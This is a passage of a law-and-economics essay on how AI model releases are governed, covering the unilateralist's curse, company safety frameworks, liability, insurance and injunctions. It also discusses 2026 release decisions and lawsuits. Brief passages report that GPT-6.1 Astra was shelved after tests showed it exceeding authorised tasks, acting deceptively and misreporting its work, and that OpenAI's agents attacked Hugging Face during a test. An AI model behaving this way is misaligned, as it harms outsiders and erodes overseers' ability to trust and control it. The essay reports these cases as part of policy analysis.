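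The 41% figure holds only if the developers' errors are independent. Real developers use some of the same tests and learn from the same outside evaluators, so they may be wrong together. If they always erred together, the figure would be 10%. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between. In the numerical example, a single public-spirited developer with a 10% error rate on high-risk models would achieve an average of 13.4. Five independent ones would achieve 11.5, if we count only the first release and assume they all have the same kind of model. That is still well above 8.0. But if even one of the five ignores harm to outsiders, the average falls back to 8.0, however careful the other four are.

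Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. The developers could share their evidence, though sharing details of a dangerous ability can itself be dangerous. Each could also be more cautious when there are more of them. In one of the paper's models, a lone decision-maker should act whenever the estimated value of the action is above zero, but each of four should act only when the estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. A company that followed this advice would lose business to any rival that didn't.

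The developers could instead vote on a release. If three of the five had to agree, the chance of a wrongful release would fall from 41% to about 0.9%, again assuming independent errors. But every voter would have a product to sell, and Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge a moral case for including the people affected by the decision. A law that binds all the developers in a country could also solve the problem within that country. The curse would remain between countries, because the government with the most favourable view of a release is the one most likely to allow it.

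One serious objection comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who ignored the majority, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on that concession to defend acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues answer the historical objection by suggesting that successes may be easier to remember, and that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. A similar excess of deference is hard to find among AI developers. Commercial pressure already pushes them towards release, so the curse adds to an existing bias.

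### Who decides inside the company

Leading developers publish safety frameworks in which they name dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them and promise certain safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. The frameworks also establish who in the company makes the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process and can reverse the decision. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision and shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it.

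In both companies, then, the people who make the first binding decision are also responsible for the business. Delegation theory offers some support for giving the decision to an intermediary instead, since Dessein identified cases in which this is the principal's best option. A board committee with its own staff might serve as that intermediary if its members cared more about outsiders than the executives do, and if it used its power to overrule the executives.

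OpenAI and Anthropic have also loosened commitments with competitors in mind. In 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with a version that dropped the promise to pause even if competitors did not.

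These changes are reasonable for a single company, because if customers and attackers can get an equally dangerous model elsewhere, restraint costs the company money and protects hardly anyone. But when every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. A framework that the developer can rewrite is also a weak substitute for a cap, which works in the standard case because the developer cannot change it after learning how profitable a broad release would be.

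### Three decisions in 2026

Developers have sometimes held back models they could have sold. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. The partners include Apple (MacRumors, 2026).

This restriction is the clearest evidence that harm from misuse can affect what a developer wants. A company with the preferences in the numerical example would have sold the model to everyone. Anthropic instead gave access only to partners, which left it room to change course. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction gave defenders a head start of about two months. It is hard to judge from outside whether that was enough, and Anthropic alone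 decided how long the head start lasted.

OpenAI faced a similar decision with GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced on August 7 that it was slowing the release because of the model's hacking capabilities, and it also expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over hacking concerns.

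OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says reaching the company's "critical" threshold means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company had strengthened its protections in response. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered the model first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers due to follow within days. The company kept the most powerful hacking capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares the staged release to Anthropic's handling of Mythos.

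The framework led OpenAI to delay the model, test it further and limit its most dangerous uses. But OpenAI had also written the threshold, run the internal tests, designed the protections and judged them good enough. An outsider could not tell from the 27-day delay whether the protections were ready by then or the company was unwilling to wait any longer.

On September 28 OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done. In tests it had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it sometimes tried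 to use external tools even when this could create safety risks, although it had become less likely to give up on hard tasks.

Shelving the model put OpenAI at a commercial disadvantage. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*, the decision came on the eve of OpenAI's annual developer conference and on the same day that Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI still planned to train the underlying model further for later versions.

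However, the case is weaker evidence about misuse than it looks. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work first hurts the customers who pay for it, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. Such faults can also harm outsiders, as they did earlier that summer when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. But a model that did exactly what a criminal told it to do would have passed a test of whether it stays within its authorised tasks.

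Both companies were under outside pressure. Semafor reports that Mythos' capabilities prompted regulatory scrutiny. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due that week, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from releasing new models without external safety checks. These decisions may show what developers do when they expect someone else to step in if they don't. Companies also chose to announce these decisions. If executives overruled a worried safety team and released a model, the public would probably not know.

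### How far the case for discretion goes

The best argument for letting developers decide rests on what they know about their own models. Discretion can also give them a reason to learn more. Ball and Gao study an initially uninformed agent who can pay to investigate, and they point out that an agent with little control over the decision gains little from knowing the truth. In their model, the principal should sometimes forbid the decision an uninformed agent would prefer, to give the agent more reason to investigate. The equivalent for an AI developer might be a rule against its usual form of release unless it has first investigated the risks.

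But letting developers decide encourages them to investigate the risk only if what they learn could change what they want to do. The developer in the numerical example would spend nothing to learn the risk, because it would release the model whatever it found. Developers also know less than governments about attackers. The argument for letting developers decide is strongest when the relevant facts concern the model itself and outside testers have not had proper access to it.

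Letting developers decide is also faster. A company can restrict a model the afternoon it discovers a problem, without a hearing or a change in the law. This speed matters a great deal for withdrawing a hosted model and responding to new kinds of attack, but less for the original release, where the delay is usually a matter of weeks. British and American government testers, for example, published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 within eleven days of its launch. A company can also release a model quickly, which is no advantage if the release includes the weights, because the company can't withdraw them afterward.

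Reputation also matters, because a developer that expects to lose customers, staff or political goodwill after a serious incident bears some of the harm. In the numerical example, suppose the developer would lose R if serious misuse occurred. It would withhold the high-risk model if 0.60 times R exceeded its profit of 10, which requires R to be above 16.7. It would still release the medium-risk model as long as R was below 40. If R is between 16.7 and 40, the developer's own decision gives the first best of 14.0, and nobody else needs to know how risky its model is. R can be much smaller than the 100 that outsiders lose, because the developer also ignores the 20 that users gain.

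This is a better defence of discretion than the knowledge argument because it would give the developer a reason to use what it knows. But it requires people to trace the harm to the model. If they could do so only one time in three, R would need to be higher, between 50 and 120. Tracing is hardest for open-weight models, and a criminal may have used several models for the same attack. A young company with few customers may have little reputation to lose, and one close to bankruptcy may prefer to take the risk.

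Letting developers decide makes the most sense for hosted models whose worst plausible misuse is modest and traceable, and the least sense for irreversible releases of models that could cause very large losses. A cap on their discretion could reflect that difference by letting them choose freely among internal use, partner access and a public service, but requiring someone else's permission to publish the weights. This cap would not be enough for a hosted model that could do severe damage within days. Reputation is not a reliable safeguard in that case either, because the customers who decide whether to punish the developer may be satisfied with a model that has harmed other people.

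## Can the threat of damages make developers weigh harm to outsiders?

A developer that expects to lose customers after a serious incident has a reason to withhold a dangerous model, but customers may not care what happens to other people. A court can give the developer a similar reason by making it pay the people harmed, a legal duty called liability. Liability leaves the release decision with the developer, who knows most about the model, but changes what the developer stands to lose. Nobody else needs to know beforehand how dangerous the model is. The court only has to establish afterwards what harm occurred and whether the developer is legally responsible for it, though even that can be hard.

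### Shavell's model

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, considers companies that can spend money on care, meaning anything that makes an accident less likely. For an AI developer, care would include safety tests, filters and staff who look for abuse. A company that spends x has an accident with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, but by less and less. An accident causes harm h. The best level of care for society minimises the total of both costs:

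x + p(x)·h

A company that only has to worry about damages minimises something different:

x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)

Here q is the probability that a suit follows an accident, y is the company's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets, since the company can't pay more than it has. If a suit is certain and the company can pay in full, the two expressions are the same, and the company chooses the first-best level of care. Otherwise it acts as if the harm were only q·min(h, y), its effective damages, and takes too little care. It takes more care as the possible harm grows, but only until the harm reaches the value of its assets.

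Shavell compares this with a regulator that sets a minimum level of care. The regulator knows how harm varies across companies but not how much harm a particular company could do, so it has to set the same standard for all. The best uniform standard is the one that would suit a company that could do an average amount of harm, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

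For example, suppose a company that spends x on care causes harm h with probability p(x) = 1/(1 + x), and that h is 25 for one company and 225 for another. Each should spend on care until the last unit spent prevents one unit of expected harm, which happens when (1 + x)² = h. The first should therefore spend 4 and the second 14.

| Arrangement | Care by the safer company | Care by the more dangerous company | Average cost of care and harm |
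|---|---|---|---|
| Liability, suit certain, ample assets (first best) | 4.0 | 14.0 | 19.0 |
| Liability, suit half the time | 2.5 | 9.6 | 20.2 |
| Uniform standard | 10.2 | 10.2 | 21.4 |
| Liability, suit a quarter of the time | 1.5 | 6.5 | 24.0 |
| Liability, suit certain, assets of only 25 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 29.0 |

Liability beats the standard here as long as the chance of a suit is above 0.38 and the companies can pay. If both companies could do the same harm, the uniform standard would be exactly right, and liability could at best equal it. Shavell proved the general version: regulation is better when suits are unlikely enough, assets low enough or companies similar enough, and liability is better otherwise. (He also found that using both is often better than using either alone.)

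Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that determine the choice between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it would face a suit, and what each system costs to run. Developers' knowledge of their models favors liability, but governments' greater knowledge of attackers weakens that case. Ability to pay favors regulation when the worst harm is very large. The chance of escaping a suit also favors regulation, since attackers often hide which model they used. Running costs usually favor liability because courts act only after someone suffers harm. But there are so few frontier models that reviewing all of them would probably cost less than litigating one large incident.

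### How large the damages should be

In the numerical example, effective damages influence the developer in the same way as a loss of reputation. The developer withholds a model when the expected loss exceeds its profit of 10, so the thresholds are the same, 16.7 for the high-risk model and 40 for the medium-risk one.

| Effective damages | Models released | Average social value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 16.7 | Low, medium and high risk | 8.0 |
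| Between 16.7 and 40 | Low and medium risk | 14.0 |
| Above 40 | Low risk only | 12.5 |

In this case, requiring the developer to pay full damages of 100 whenever harm occurs would deter too much. The developer would pay for all the harm but receive only a third of the benefit, so it would withhold the medium-risk model even though releasing it is worth 5 to society. If the developer could charge users for the whole benefit of 30, damages of 100 would lead to the best outcome for society. With a profit of only 10, it makes the right decisions if its chance of having to pay the full 100 after harm occurs is between 17% and 40%.

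No court could aim for such a range, but setting damages too high does less harm than setting them too low. The loss compared with the first best is 1.5 if damages are too high and 6.0 if they are too low. Damages also add to any loss of reputation, so the two together can deter a developer even when neither would alone.

Liability also gives the developer a reason to investigate its model's risk. With effective damages of 30, a developer that didn't know whether its model was high-risk would release it, expecting to pay 6.6 in damages and keep 3.4. If it knew, it would withhold a high-risk model and earn 5.0 on average, so it would pay up to 1.6 to find out. Without liability or a reputation to lose, it would pay nothing.

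These figures assume strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. Under the more common rule of negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a court treated a release as negligent whenever the expected harm exceeded the total benefit. The developer could then release the medium-risk model without fear of damages, and any effective damages above 16.7 would give the first best. However, the court would have to work out, after a disaster, whether the probability had been 0.25 or 0.60. If it looked only at the quality of the safeguards, a developer with good safeguards could release a high-risk model and owe nothing. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, notes that negligence has this weakness in general, because companies that take due care don't pay for the harm their activity causes and so may engage in too much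 of that activity.

### Developers who underestimate the risk

Damages affect a developer's decision only through what it expects to pay. Suppose effective damages are 30 and the developer believes its high-risk model has a 0.30 probability of serious misuse, when the true probability is 0.60. It expects to pay 9 and would earn 10, so it releases the model. Its true expected payment is 18, but it won't discover that until later.

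Guerreiro and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a charge equal to the harm that actually occurs. When developer and society have the same beliefs about the risk, the charge makes the developer's decisions about testing and release socially optimal. When the developer is more optimistic, it sometimes releases a model that society would withhold, because it expects a smaller charge than society does. A developer that sees no chance of harm ignores the charge.

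In their model, the developer also captures all of the users' expected benefit through its price, so full damages do not deter too much, unlike in the numerical example.

Larger damages could compensate for optimism if all developers were equally optimistic. In the example, a developer that halves every probability would make the right decisions with effective damages between 33.3 and 80. One that sees only a third of the true risk would need damages between 50 and 120. But a developer with accurate estimates needs damages below 40, so no single amount works for both this developer and the most optimistic one. A court would have to set damages according to each developer's beliefs, which it can't observe. A charge imposed before release has the same problem, and Guerreiro and colleagues point out that developers would pretend to be pessimistic if that lowered the charge.

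How much this matters depends on why the developer disagrees with everyone else. If it sees less danger because it has better evidence, society gains from letting it act on that evidence and pay damages if it is wrong. But the developer may see less danger because optimists are more likely to found AI companies, in which case liability won't prevent its mistakes. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right until something goes wrong. Shavell's 1983 paper includes a mixed case that probably fits AI better, in which the company knows its own circumstances but only the regulator knows a factor that affects everyone's risk, such as the strength of criminal groups. If companies underestimate that factor, they take even less care than they would under weak damages alone.

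### Harm that exceeds the developer's assets

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court might award. Even a rich company can be judgment-proof if it can do enough damage. Shavell's 1986 paper gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility can't lose more than its $100 million, so it may build the plant when it shouldn't and then spend too little on safety.

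Companies that can't afford to pay full damages may take too little care, but a negligence rule reduces this problem. A company that takes due care pays nothing under negligence, while under strict liability extra care only makes a payment less likely. Negligence therefore gives companies a stronger incentive, and they start taking due care at a lower level of wealth.

The largest AI developers can pay for most harms that have reached court so far. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to a trillion US dollars. A lawyer for seven families whose relatives a ChatGPT user had killed or injured expected to ask a jury for at least one billion, about a tenth of one percent of that valuation. The small share doesn't make the damages a weak deterrent, because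 the company should compare them with the cost of preventing the harm. A team to refer dangerous users to the police would cost far less than a billion dollars.

But no company could pay for the harm if someone used a model to shut down a country's hospitals or start a pandemic, and a smaller developer could go bankrupt over much less. In the numerical example, a developer with assets below 16.7 releases everything even if it is certain to be sued.

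The law can also set damages below the harm. In CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026), the lawyers explain that the families sued in the United States because Canada caps damages for pain and suffering at about 470,000 Canadian dollars, and in British Columbia parents can usually recover nothing for the wrongful death of a child. Even a rich company that faced suits only there could cause several deaths and pay very little.

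### When a criminal causes the harm

Most liability law deals with people who cause harm themselves, so when someone misuses an AI model, the obvious person to hold liable is the user. In *Manufacturer Liability for Harm Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2005) ask when the manufacturer should pay as well. They conclude that it should not if users have enough money to pay for the harm they do, because those users will take care and will buy a safer product if it saves them more in damages than it costs.

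If users can't pay for all the harm they cause, but are otherwise alike, the most efficient rule is for the user to pay what they can and the manufacturer to pay the rest. Serious misuse of AI fits this case fairly well. The attacker may be penniless, dead or anonymous in another country, so the developer would often have to pay for nearly all the harm.

But AI users are not alike. The manufacturer would have to recover the expected shortfall through its price, which hospitals and fraudsters alike would pay. Hay and Spier found that this distorts the quantity sold when the customers most willing to pay are more or less dangerous than average. A criminal who can steal a million dollars with a model will not mind a higher subscription fee, while a student might cancel. The rule also distorts product safety when customers differ in wealth. According to the 2003 version of Hay and Spier's paper,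 some customers then subsidise others and the manufacturer adds too many safety features. For example, a bank's security team could pay for any harm it caused but might still have to accept refusals designed for anonymous users. In either case, making only users liable can be the better rule.

The 2003 version also discusses gun manufacturers. In 2005 the US Congress protected them from most suits over crimes committed with their guns. No equivalent federal law protects AI developers, so courts have to apply general principles.

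In American law, a plaintiff who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the harm. Another person's crime can break the link between breach and harm, but usually not if the crime was foreseeable. A locksmith who gives strangers copies of a house key can't put all the blame on the burglar. An AI developer that has published a threshold for dangerous hacking ability would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen a hacker using its model. It could still argue that it owed no duty to the plaintiff.

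Causation may be the harder part. A developer should pay only for the harm its model added, which is also how the numerical example counts harm. If an attacker could have done the same with a search engine, the model added little. But suppose five companies offer equally capable models. The developer of the one the attacker used can truthfully say that the attacker would otherwise have used one of the other four. If courts always accepted that argument, none of the five would pay, and all of them would have a reason to release.

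### Suits by people who never used the model

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. According to Fortune (2025), Adams' estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. Adams was an outsider in the strict sense, but the case isn't a typical example of misuse, because the estate argues that the product was defective in reinforcing a sick man's beliefs, not that it helped a capable criminal.

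Soelberg's own estate sued separately in federal court, and OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause that suit because the two cases overlapped. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged violence against Adams and whether it encouraged Soelberg's suicide were not necessarily the same question, and that OpenAI might have known about one risk but not the other. The ruling was procedural, but the distinction could matter to outsiders, who may have to prove that a developer knew or should have known of a danger to people other than its users.

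A San Francisco court is handling a group of cases together, including the Adams case, as the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) shows. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases and describes most of the alleged harm as psychological harm to users or their relatives. By early December 2026, no ruling had emerged on whether OpenAI owed Adams a duty or caused her death.

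By far the largest set of claims by outsiders concerns a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people on February 10, 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claims that OpenAI's automated system flagged her account for planning gun violence about eight months earlier, and that company leaders overruled a safety team's recommendation to tell the police. According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI closed the account and she then opened another. OpenAI says the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral because it showed no imminent and credible risk. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for the failure to report her.

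*OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) counts 30 new suits filed in September alone over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits over the shooting. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), OpenAI argued that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech, that ChatGPT is an online service and not a product, and that the company had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI also said that none of the shooter's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

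The argument about warnings concerns an exception in California law, which since the 1976 *Tarasoff* case has required psychotherapists to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. One plaintiff wants the court to apply the same duty to OpenAI. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports the company's reply that this standard shouldn't apply to it.

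The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, had not ruled on the motion to dismiss by early December, but she had ordered OpenAI to let the public see the shooter's conversations. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that her December 3 ruling allows only narrow redactions, such as advice on making weapons. A suit can therefore expose a developer's private information and further harm its reputation before anyone wins. On December 17 she is due to hear OpenAI's request to move the cases to British Columbia. Because British Columbia limits damages, the choice of court could affect what OpenAI has to pay as much as any finding about its conduct.

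OpenAI has made similar arguments about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argued that chatbots are not liable when a criminal uses factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*) and that it could not have known the shooter's plans (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

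Plaintiffs have done better at this early stage when the victim was a user. Futurism reports that a Florida judge refused to dismiss a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. For outsiders, q in Shavell's formula remains very uncertain because it depends on whether a claim succeeds as well as whether one is filed, and no court has yet made a developer pay for what a user did to somebody else.

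The cases so far are also easier to trace than most misuse would be. Police identified the killers, and their conversations were stored on OpenAI's servers or posted online. A hospital attacked by a ransomware gang would have encrypted files but not the gang's chat history.

The Tumbler Ridge claims could even discourage companies from monitoring their users. They rest largely on what OpenAI learned about one user through its own monitoring. If courts make companies pay for dangers they detect but not for dangers they never look for, a company can reduce its liability by monitoring less. A developer that publishes a model's weights sees no conversations, so it would have nothing to report. To avoid rewarding companies for not looking, courts would have to hold developers responsible for what reasonable monitoring would have found.

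The suits also focus more on how OpenAI ran its service than on whether it should have released the model. Soelberg's estate comes closest to challenging the release itself, alleging that OpenAI rushed or ignored safety procedures before it launched GPT-4o, the version he used. A court can award damages only after a release has caused harm, whereas an injunction could stop the release beforehand.

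### Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

If a suit follows only one incident in ten, a court could restore the incentive by awarding ten times the harm. Damages beyond the victim's loss, called punitive damages, can make up for a low chance of suit but not for a lack of assets, because a company's effective damages can't exceed the chance of suit, q, times its assets, y. To reach 16.7 in the numerical example with a one-in-ten chance of suit, the award and the developer's assets would both have to be above 167.

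In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a different use of punitive damages, to address disasters so large that no developer could pay for them. A court couldn't collect full damages after such a disaster, so Weil would have it charge for the risk earlier, when the same kind of failure causes a smaller harm. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs 100,000 more than the developer owns. The developer ignores an expected loss of 100. If the model also has a 1-in-5 chance of causing a smaller incident through the same kind of failure, punitive damages of 500 for that incident would add 100 to the developer's expected costs, matching the loss it ignored.

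This works only if smaller incidents tend to come first and the developer can afford the larger award. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that hasn't happened, and liability was supposed to make such estimates unnecessary. The US Supreme Court added another obstacle in 2003, when it said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller incident cost its victims 20, an award of 500 would be 25 times the compensation.

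Compulsory insurance deals with the shortage of assets more directly. Few judgment-proof companies would buy full insurance voluntarily. To explain why, Shavell (1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. Seventy percent of the premium for full coverage would pay for losses the person would not bear if uninsured. If the law requires full coverage, the premium reflects the whole expected harm, and the company has to weigh all of it when deciding whether to go ahead.

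Shavell shows that a company required to buy insurance takes the efficient level of care if the insurer can observe its precautions and adjust the premium to match. If the insurer can't observe them, the company takes no care at all, because the insurer pays for everything and the premium stays the same. Compulsory insurance is then worse than leaving the company uninsured with its own assets at risk.

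A similar problem affects the release decision in the numerical example. Full coverage for harm of 100 would cost 5 for the low-risk model, 25 for the medium-risk one and 60 for the high-risk one. A developer that earns 10 would release only the first, for an average value of 12.5. But an insurer that couldn't tell the models apart would charge 22 for each. The developer would then release none, and the average value would be 0, compared with 8.0 without any liability. Insurance moves the information problem to the insurer. The insurer can refuse coverage until the developer hands over its test results, which gives it some of a regulator's power. But it has few past incidents from which to calculate a premium.

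Shavell also considers extending liability to others who have money and some control over the company, such as its shareholders or a parent company. Adams' estate has tried something similar by suing Microsoft, and several of the suits against OpenAI name Altman personally. Another option is to require developers to hold a minimum level of assets, but this would exclude small developers that could pay for the expected harm from their models, though not for the worst case.

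### Effects on innovation

Developers may respond to liability by withdrawing useful products as well as dangerous ones. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a sudden increase in the liability risk of American companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. After the increase, innovation in implants by the suppliers' customers fell sharply compared with innovation in unaffected fields, but the suppliers' own patenting did not change significantly.

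A frontier developer resembles the polymer companies because thousands of businesses build products on its models. Liability might barely slow its research, but it might lead the developer to refuse customers in medicine or security, where one bad outcome could cost more than the account is worth.

Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, matched lawsuits with new products from leading medical device companies and found a narrower effect. After suits over one category of device, both the defendants and other companies in that category introduced fewer new products there, but not in other categories. The companies' patenting did not slow. Suits about one kind of AI misuse might similarly discourage particular services without slowing the whole field.

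Fewer launches can be beneficial, though. In the numerical example, effective damages above 40 stop half of all releases but raise the average value from 8.0 to 12.5. Medical implants also differ from AI models because their failures harm patients who chose them and hoped to benefit, whereas AI misuse can harm people with no connection to the product. Without liability, a developer has less reason to protect those people.

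Open-weight models are the hardest case for liability. A company that sells access to a hosted model can raise its price to cover expected damages, but a company that gives its weights away has no price to raise. Even modest expected damages might stop it from releasing weights that are worth far more to users than the harm they cause, if courts could trace every attack to the model used. If courts could trace almost none, liability would not stop even the most dangerous release. Developers' decisions would therefore depend more on how well attackers hide which model they used than on whether a release does more good than harm.

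## Can a court stop a release before anyone is harmed?

A court can issue an injunction, an order that forbids or requires an act, and can punish people who disobey it. An injunction against a release gives the release decision to a judge, whereas damages awarded after the harm leave it with the developer. The judge has to assess the danger before anything has happened.

### A veto or a price

In 1972, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed described the underlying choice between property rules and liability rules. A property rule gives the holder of an interest a veto, so nobody may take your house unless you agree to sell at their price. A liability rule gives the holder compensation instead, so a driver who crashes into your porch didn't need your consent but owes you whatever a court decides the damage is worth.

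Courts sometimes have to choose between stopping a harmful activity and making the company pay for the damage. In 1970 New York's highest court considered a cement plant near Albany whose dust damaged neighbouring properties. The plant had cost more than $45 million and the neighbours' losses came to $185,000, so the court let the company keep operating if it paid for the permanent damage. An injunction would have let a few neighbours close the plant or demand a large share of its value in return for letting it run.

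Compensation was workable there because the court could value the loss and the company could pay for it. Lawyers call a harm irreparable when money can't make up for it. Deaths from an attack on a hospital are irreparable. A loss far beyond the developer's assets is nearly as bad, since the victims would never receive most of what they were owed. The case for a veto is strongest in these cases, because a right to compensation would be worth little.

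But a veto works badly when millions of people hold it. Calabresi and Melamed favoured liability rules where bargaining would cost too much, and no developer could ask every outsider for consent. A single representative of the outsiders would face the same information problem as in Coase's bargain. In the numerical example, a representative who knew only the averages would demand at least 22 for consent, so the developer, which earns 10, would never release anything.

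A judge can avoid the bargaining by deciding for everyone, including the users, but must still work out whether this model is the one in five that is dangerous.

### What a plaintiff has to show

A US federal court first asks whether the plaintiff has standing, a personal stake in the dispute. The plaintiff must show that the defendant's conduct has caused or will imminently cause them a concrete injury, and that a court order would remedy it.

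Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate, failed this test in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Hunt asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company had adequate safety measures. The court dismissed the suit after four months, finding the feared harms too speculative and no different for Hunt than for anyone else in Hawaii. An order against OpenAI would also have left similar products from other companies on sale. Quoting an earlier ruling, the court said plaintiffs were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting". It allowed Hunt to try again, and Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025) reports a new request for an injunction that October.

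The standing test is hard to meet when the threat is future misuse by unknown people, even if the danger is real. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of leading to a serious attack on one of 6,000 hospitals. Each hospital's own risk is then only 0.01%. Two news outlets that sued OpenAI over copyright failed for a similar reason. According to JURIST's *US judge dismisses media outlets’ copyright suit against OpenAI* (2024), the judge refused an injunction because they had not shown a "substantial risk" that ChatGPT would reproduce their articles, given how much other text it had learned from.

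Courts can move fast when they know who is in danger and from whom. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would do so again. Four days later a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a hearing in May (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order put almost no burden on the company. An order against a whole model would heavily burden the developer and its users, and the plaintiff seeking it couldn't name the attacker.

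To get an injunction before trial, a plaintiff with standing must also show that they are likely to win the case, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the injunction is in the public interest. The US Supreme Court set out this test in 2008, when it lifted limits on naval sonar training that environmental groups had won to protect whales. It said that a mere possibility of irreparable harm was not enough, and that the navy's need to train outweighed the harm the groups feared. An AI developer could similarly argue that the country needs to stay ahead of China.

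In the numerical example, blocking a high-risk model makes society better off by 30, while blocking one of the others makes it worse off by 17.5 on average. A judge should therefore ban a model permanently once the chance that it is high-risk exceeds 37%. Plaintiffs in civil trials normally have to show that their claims are more likely true than not. A judge who applied that standard to the model's danger would allow releases when the chance is between 37% and 50%, even though society would be better off if they were blocked.

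A temporary halt can make sense on weaker evidence, especially if the release would be irreversible. Suppose the halt lasts until a trial reveals whether the model is worth releasing, and the delay destroys a tenth of the value of a worthwhile release. Halting every release would be worth 12.6 on average, compared with 8.0 for allowing them all. If the delay destroyed more than 43% of the value, halting every release would be worse than allowing them all. Civil cases often take more than a year to reach trial, and the model might be obsolete by the verdict.

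A plaintiff who wins a court order halting a release usually has to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order proves wrong. Judges have some discretion over the amount, but few charities could post a bond large enough to cover the lost profits from a flagship model.

### The suit against five developers

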